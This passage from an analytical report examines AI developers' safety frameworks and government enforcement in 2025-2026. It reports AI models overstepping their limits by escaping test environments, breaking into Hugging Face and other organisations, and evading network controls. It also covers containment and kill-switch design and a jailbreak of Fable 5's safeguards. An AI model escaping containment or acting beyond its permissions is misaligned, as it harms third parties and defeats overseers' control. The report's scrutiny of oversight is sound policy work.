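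The experts were particularly critical of companies that had withdrawn earlier promises. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. An audit that compares a company's conduct only with its current framework would miss these changes.

The index is less useful for testing whether commitments work, because companies get credit just for making some of them, such as by signing the EU code. They also get credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. No company had promised the White House or the Seoul summit that it would endorse such a call. The experts could also weight the indicators within each area as they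 liked.

Unlike the White House audit, the index includes companies that did not sign the commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which were not among the sixteen signatories at Seoul, scored 0.47 and 0.87. Mistral, xAI and Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.33, 0.65 and 0.88. Signing evidently did not guarantee a higher score than non-signatories received. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese companies work under different laws and the experts gave them some credit for other safety pledges. But it fits the pattern in the White House scores, where the main divide was between a few leading American developers and the other signatories.

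### Before and after the first binding rules

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, it was too early to assess their effect on risk management in detail. Later evidence suggests that frameworks have become longer but not clearly stricter.

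The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. In a newer edition the following summer, Meta's grade rose, those of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell, and the other three did not change. The institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The grades are a poor measure of the laws' effect because the institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire. Evidence for the newer edition ended two months before the Commission could fine anyone under Article 55.

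In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced twelve revisions commitment by commitment. About 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes too lowers the share to just under half.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates", although the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions. Without the number, outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

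Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's account of the revision. For 64 per cent of changes, the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. Under a more lenient test, which accepted a general reference to the type of commitment, 30 per cent went unmentioned. By the stricter test, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

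The share of undisclosed changes was 60 per cent in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78 to 72 per cent. The disclosure figures cover three revisions before the law and five after, so differences of this size could easily be chance, and Zhu does not claim that the law caused them. The law may also not apply to some of the companies.

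Zhu found a larger shift in what companies added. New commitments made up 26 per cent of all material changes before January 2026 and 43 per cent afterwards. One revision by Meta accounted for nearly half of the later additions, but the share still rises to 32 per cent without it. This agrees with the institute's finding that frameworks had become fuller. It does not show that the frameworks constrain companies more, since a company can add minor procedures while deleting a promise to stop.

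Moving a commitment to another document can also weaken it less than it seems to. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework. Zhu counted such moves as weakenings, but this one may have made the commitments easier for California to enforce. The 75 per cent figure stays the same if all such moves are excluded.

The coding warrants some caution because Claude models did most of the first pass and all of the reliability checks, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more closely about whether a commitment had become weaker, so the finding on weakening is more reliable.

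SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what changed. A company could comply by explaining that it had made its safeguards more flexible, without identifying the promises it had dropped. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 24 weakenings. That does not establish a violation, because the statute does not define a material modification and Zhu applied the term to individual commitments rather than to the whole framework.

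Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. A copy with every edit marked would be enough, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0 in February 2026, its largest revision, in which Zhu found 56 weakenings and four strengthenings. The AI Office could make similar comparisons without a new law, because companies that signed the EU code must send it each updated framework within five business days.

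## What happened when companies' own policies were tested

Scores show how many promises a company has kept, but many of those promises were easy to keep. A commitment is harder to keep when it would delay a product or help a rival. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training under certain conditions, and a year earlier other companies had released models without the safety documents critics expected. But in 2026 companies also held back a model and halted training, though no law appears to have required them to.

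### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

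The policy had some effect while the promise was in force. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included automated filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it improved these filters to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and the filters were an expense. Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable, so the episode does not show what it would have done if compliance had been very expensive.

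Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise before Anthropic reached the higher levels, whose safeguards it had left largely undefined. The company first cited the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such trials ended.

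Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time that security was needed, but it said the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's intent.

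The company's main defence was a collective-action argument. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that if one developer paused while others carried on, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". If Anthropic paused for six months and a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public would face the danger just as soon, and Anthropic would have lost customers and influence. A pause protects people only if the other leading developers also pause, and no company can arrange that alone.

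Critics replied that a promise is of little use if a company withdraws it when it becomes difficult to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety commitments worthless. He also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic would not. The collective-action argument may be a good reason not to pause, but competition was already foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, so the argument was an equally good reason not to make it.

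Anthropic did not break the policy's own rules, since it was free to amend the text. There is also no clear evidence that the old wording would have required it to pause in 2026. The best explanation for the change is "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, because Anthropic gave these reasons in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. This fits the theory that voluntary rules weaken when the threat of legislation recedes. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it does not require a framework to include a promise to pause.

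### Late and missing documents

Companies have also fallen short on promises that would have been easy to keep. In 2023 Google promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a safety document about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual report on a model's abilities and risks. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. Both companies could argue they had kept their word, because the pledge let them judge which releases were significant.

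The Seoul pledge had a fixed deadline, which left less room to dispute whether companies had complied. xAI published only a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would produce a revised version within three months, but took about six. Mistral AI and Z.ai missed the deadline by more than a year. Writing a framework takes a few people some weeks, so expense is unlikely to explain the delays. The companies more likely had other priorities and expected no serious consequences.

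Some of the companies that met the deadline had little left to do. OpenAI reported its progress just before the French summit in *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) and pointed to its Preparedness Framework. It had published that framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot have prompted it.

A company can also depart from its policy without noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone undetected for eleven months, and revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of it. An outsider reading the company's published policy would probably not have found the gap. The disclosure supports the case for regular risk reports, which Anthropic's policy has required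 since February 2026, but it also means that the company's assurances about these safeguards were wrong for most of a year.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

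Anthropic seems to have held back the model because of a risk that its main policy barely addressed. Even in August, the company's risk report covered autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi called that omission odd.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic some sales, but it also had commercial advantages. If criminals had used a newly released model to break into a hospital, the damage to Anthropic's reputation could have outweighed several months of revenue. Describing a model as too dangerous for general release also attracts attention, and the programme gave large organisations a reason to work closely with the company. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The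 delay of about two months gave Anthropic time to build protections, but it was too short to show that the company would give up a product entirely.

Anthropic most likely restricted access because it was concerned about misuse and about being blamed for it. Fear of regulation may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Anthropic has not published how much revenue it expected to lose or whether it had enough computing capacity to serve the general public in April, and both facts would help settle the question. If capacity was short, the restriction may have cost it very little.

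### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did address hacking. It defines a Critical level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI would decide what was adequate, so it could decide when to end the halt.

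Two events tested the policy in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the breach. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitored.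 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

The dates suggest that the breach mattered more than the threshold, at least at first. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported that the two-week pause began in late July, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The threshold better explains what followed, since OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and other cyber work. The company denied that the measures were simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

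It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its framework to the letter, because some Astra training and evaluation continued, though in more secure environments. The company could reply that it did not confirm Astra was Critical until 1 September, or that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework just as its strictest provisions began to matter.

Anthropic is a useful comparison with OpenAI because it had removed its own promise to pause six months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. But after disclosing incidents of its own, Anthropic also paused parts of its work, then resumed most of it under new safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*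 (2026)). Only OpenAI still had a clause about halting, yet both companies stopped some work after their models acted without permission. Their incidents and pauses differed in scale, but the comparison suggests that the incidents influenced the companies more than their written commitments did.

Political pressure was also growing. *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article on a congressman's website, linked the company's new controls to calls in Congress for an AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI may have hoped that visible restraint would make such a law seem less urgent. It also had an immediate reason to stop, because it had just learned that its models could break out of the systems meant to contain them.

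### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August for the most serious alarms, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

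OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It abandoned that model's training and planned to start again with better alignment measures. The eleven-day pause was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. It lasted until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Fear of another damaging incident explains the pause better than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI was already facing a Senate investigation and a series of revelations about what its agents had done over the summer, and carrying on would have been much harder to defend if this escape had later come to light. The company also had its own property and customers to protect, since its agents had already leaked users' private images and a researcher's access token. Public reaction to the escape cannot have caused the pause, because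 OpenAI did not disclose the escape until 25 September, five days after the pause began. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have stopped for such a minor escape without that summer's scandal.

OpenAI used the time to add two independent layers of blocking, and then had its strongest models attack the new defences. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models broke out of hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. By November the company had also built a central control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The order takes effect in the underlying computing system, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into their own program.

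OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turned these changes into a new level 1 policy. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence of safety is insufficient. It also concedes that alignment (training a model to behave as intended) is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm during research without strict containment. The policy is stricter about training than the previous framework, but OpenAI can still change it alone.

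After the pause, OpenAI made much the same collective-action argument as Anthropic had in February. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post saying that pausing had been a competitive disadvantage, and that a developer holding back alone could fall behind. OpenAI proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked. It left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass.

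Rivals may find it risky to arrange such a slowdown among themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call. Their statements helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to change developers' incentives and help them coordinate. Both companies had therefore concluded that their own policies could not support a long pause.

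### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies gave outsiders more access to their work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic reasoned that publishing some safety-relevant information would help criminals or competitors, but that independent experts could examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

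Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes this power to require removals. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers can distinguish a report with weak evidence from one whose evidence is secret.

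OpenAI announced its arrangement with four outside organisations a month later. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a critical report that appears after a model's release can no longer affect the decision to release it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal authority over the bank, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies it assesses. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some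 of them. But METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. The objection about authority is more serious, since METR could solve the other problems by hiring more people or moving offices.

The September pledge at the White House does not explain Anthropic's decision well, because Amodei had already committed the company to embedded evaluators by the middle of that month. OpenAI made its decision after the pledge, which may have influenced it more. In July, Illinois had also passed a law making audits compulsory in 2028, which gave every large developer a reason to gain experience before then with auditors it had chosen itself. Both companies also needed to restore trust after the summer's incidents. The public record does not show which reason mattered most.

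### How fast Anthropic was speeding up

METR's work soon produced an uncomfortable result for Anthropic, its host. The company's policy treats AI that greatly speeds up AI research as a major risk, because new dangers could then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

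METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is only 1.5 per cent below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was literally consistent with the company's best estimate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

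METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

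METR's separate October assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want to remove the same information, and readers cannot judge how much of it was dangerous.

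On 10 November, five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's findings may have made the August position hard to maintain. The company's lawyers also had reason to be cautious, because false statements in such a filing carry liability. The dates fit either explanation, as well as the simpler one that the company's research had sped up since August.

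Anthropic's current policy did not require it to stop when it met the threshold, because the policy promises a delay only under certain conditions, most of which depend on competitors. The policy it replaced in February would have required a pause if the company reached a new capability level without adequate safeguards. The old and new thresholds are not identical, and Anthropic's safeguards might have been good enough to avoid a pause. But the company dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before announcing that it had reached one of the thresholds it considered most dangerous.

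## What happened when governments used legal powers

Governments had used legal powers against frontier developers only a few times by December 2026. The most disruptive use was an American export control order, which cut off access to two of Anthropic's models within hours. California and the EU had laws written for frontier AI, but officials had not announced a fine under either.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

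Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a few trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

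At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

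*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' differing accounts of what led to the letter. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find.

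If Sacks is right, the same company received the same demand twice within days, once as a request and once as an order, and acted only on the order. That would make this an unusually clear comparison between the two. But Sacks was defending the government's decision, and Anthropic described the episode as a misunderstanding.

Before the government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier that, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product worse for paying customers. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, set up teams for joint research, and provide computing power for government tests.

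The order constrained Anthropic, but it may not have made the public much safer. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also said that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government could have responded by publishing its own assessment, but the letter contained none.

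### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, an unpublished notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

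The legal reasoning became public only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the department had relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not explain which military uses the models would support, or why a rule about those countries justified restricting everyone else. The department also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

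A larger difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 may not be receiving an export. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the company has "released" the technology. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. The government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

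The government could argue that access to a model is nearly as good as having the model. A rival can send the model millions of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies of doing this. The argument is weak, according to Harvard Law Review. Export rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

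Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. Some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use regulated cyberattack software. But that would more naturally justify controlling those answers than banning all foreign use. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law went that far.

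No court settled the question. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a statement from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, so a developer would have fewer arguments than in an ordinary case. A dispute that lasts 18 days is also likely to end before a judge can rule.

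### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the general public. OpenAI had shown its plans to officials, who asked it to start with a limited preview. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the government would approve customers case by case, but its criteria were unclear. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of prospective customers and received feedback on them.

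This was legally voluntary, so it belongs at level 3 of the scale. It also went further than the executive order Trump had signed earlier that month. The order envisaged developers and officials choosing the first users together, but the framework for doing so did not yet exist. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because it kept useful tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

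OpenAI's own policy did not require it to hold the model back, because it had found that Sol, the most powerful version, was below the Critical threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It did have its own reasons for caution, since it planned further testing during the preview and said that benchmarks could not capture every possible misuse. Those reasons could explain a gradual release, but not why the government needed to see the customer list. The request therefore probably changed what OpenAI did, restricting sales for a few weeks. GPT-5.6 reached general release in July.

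OpenAI may have agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026). This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's prediction that a severe sanction would make gentle requests more effective. However, OpenAI was already working closely with the administration and might have agreed without the threat.

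Critics thought the two cases amounted to a licensing system without published rules. Roytburg and Nolan quoted Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A company that officials treated unfairly would have no published standard to appeal to and, in the GPT-5.6 case, no order to challenge.

### What members of Congress objected to

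On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind the order, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Congressman Liccardo's office. Kessler later told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, so the restriction received less internal review than a request for an exception to it normally would.

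Five Democratic senators sent a longer list of questions on 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the security concerns might be real and objected mainly to the process. They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether a company would receive notice, a chance to present technical evidence, and an appeal. They also asked about model changes that officials might request informally under threat of export controls, and how the government would record those requests.

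The senators argued that an unpredictable process could drive customers to Chinese models. If an American hospital or an allied government cannot be sure that a model will still be available next week, it has a reason to build its systems around something else. This worry is reasonable, because Anthropic's American customers lost access even though the government had restricted only foreigners. The senators also noted that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of a lasting shift.

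Another danger is that officials will use such powers against companies they dislike. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but developers who believe that sanctions depend on their relations with the administration have more reason to please officials than to make their models safer.

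Anthropic wrote in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The senators took a similar position and asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute.

### One break-in under two laws

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

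California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Legislators set the threshold high because they had catastrophes in mind, so an AI can break into another company's computers during a test and do serious damage without its developer having to report it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, argued that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. The break-in supports the complaint that SB 53 is too narrow, but it does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident, because a duty to report takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

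The EU's reporting duty was broader, since the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. OpenAI therefore had to consider a legal notification to the EU for an incident it did not have to report in its home state.

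The timing of that notice matters because the code gives signatories five days to report such breaches. The notice is some evidence that the duty affected OpenAI before any penalty was available, but not strong evidence, because OpenAI also told the public and Hugging Face would have had its own reasons to complain. OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident in May, when the law was the same.

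On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under its proposal, the law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

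The proposal would have closed little more than the gap that the July break-in exposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The September escape that led OpenAI to pause training might not qualify, because the model did not obviously break into anyone else's systems.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to support a stricter law, though these do not make the proposal a bad one. It was already paying for new monitoring, so a legal requirement would add little to its costs while imposing similar costs on rivals that had not yet invested. The requirement would also spare OpenAI from being the only company expected to disclose embarrassing incidents.

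### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission began using its new powers three weeks after it received them. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

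Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Officials separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

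The Commission's first step was mild: it sent a request. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and if that also fails, it can fine the company. This follows the logic of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but a cautious regulator may take months to reach the fine.

By October the requests had a more specific purpose. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the office had asked about security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

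A formal request is more useful than an informal one because the company cannot choose which questions to leave unanswered. By early December, however, neither the Commission nor the two companies had publicly linked a change in safety practices to the requests. OpenAI had tightened its containment over the summer and again after the September escape, but its own incidents are enough to explain both changes.

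Some lawyers argued that the Act did not apply to the break-ins. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On this view, a developer testing an unreleased model has no duties under Article 55, even if the model escapes and attacks someone. The exemption sensibly lets universities and companies run experiments without first satisfying product rules. But a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it, and the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

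The lawyers' argument may be weaker for the Hugging Face case than for others. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) notes that one of the models involved was Sol. OpenAI had begun selling Sol to selected customers in June, and if it was already on the European market, the Commission could argue that testing it was no longer pre-market research. The Act's exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it had intended a closed test and that an accident did not turn it into a real-world one. A ruling for the companies would leave a large gap in the law, because a developer could avoid Article 55 by keeping a dangerous model for internal research.

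The AI Office also had few staff. Stan reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. By comparison, METR had placed six people inside Anthropic alone. A team of 36 can read documents from several companies, but it would struggle to run its own long evaluations of every advanced model, particularly when developers release new ones every few months. The chance of detecting a violation may therefore be too low for even the Act's large fines to deter much.

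### The missing risk tiers

The clearest test of SB 53 concerns OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with the law. In the framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will then place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, and higher tiers require different protections.

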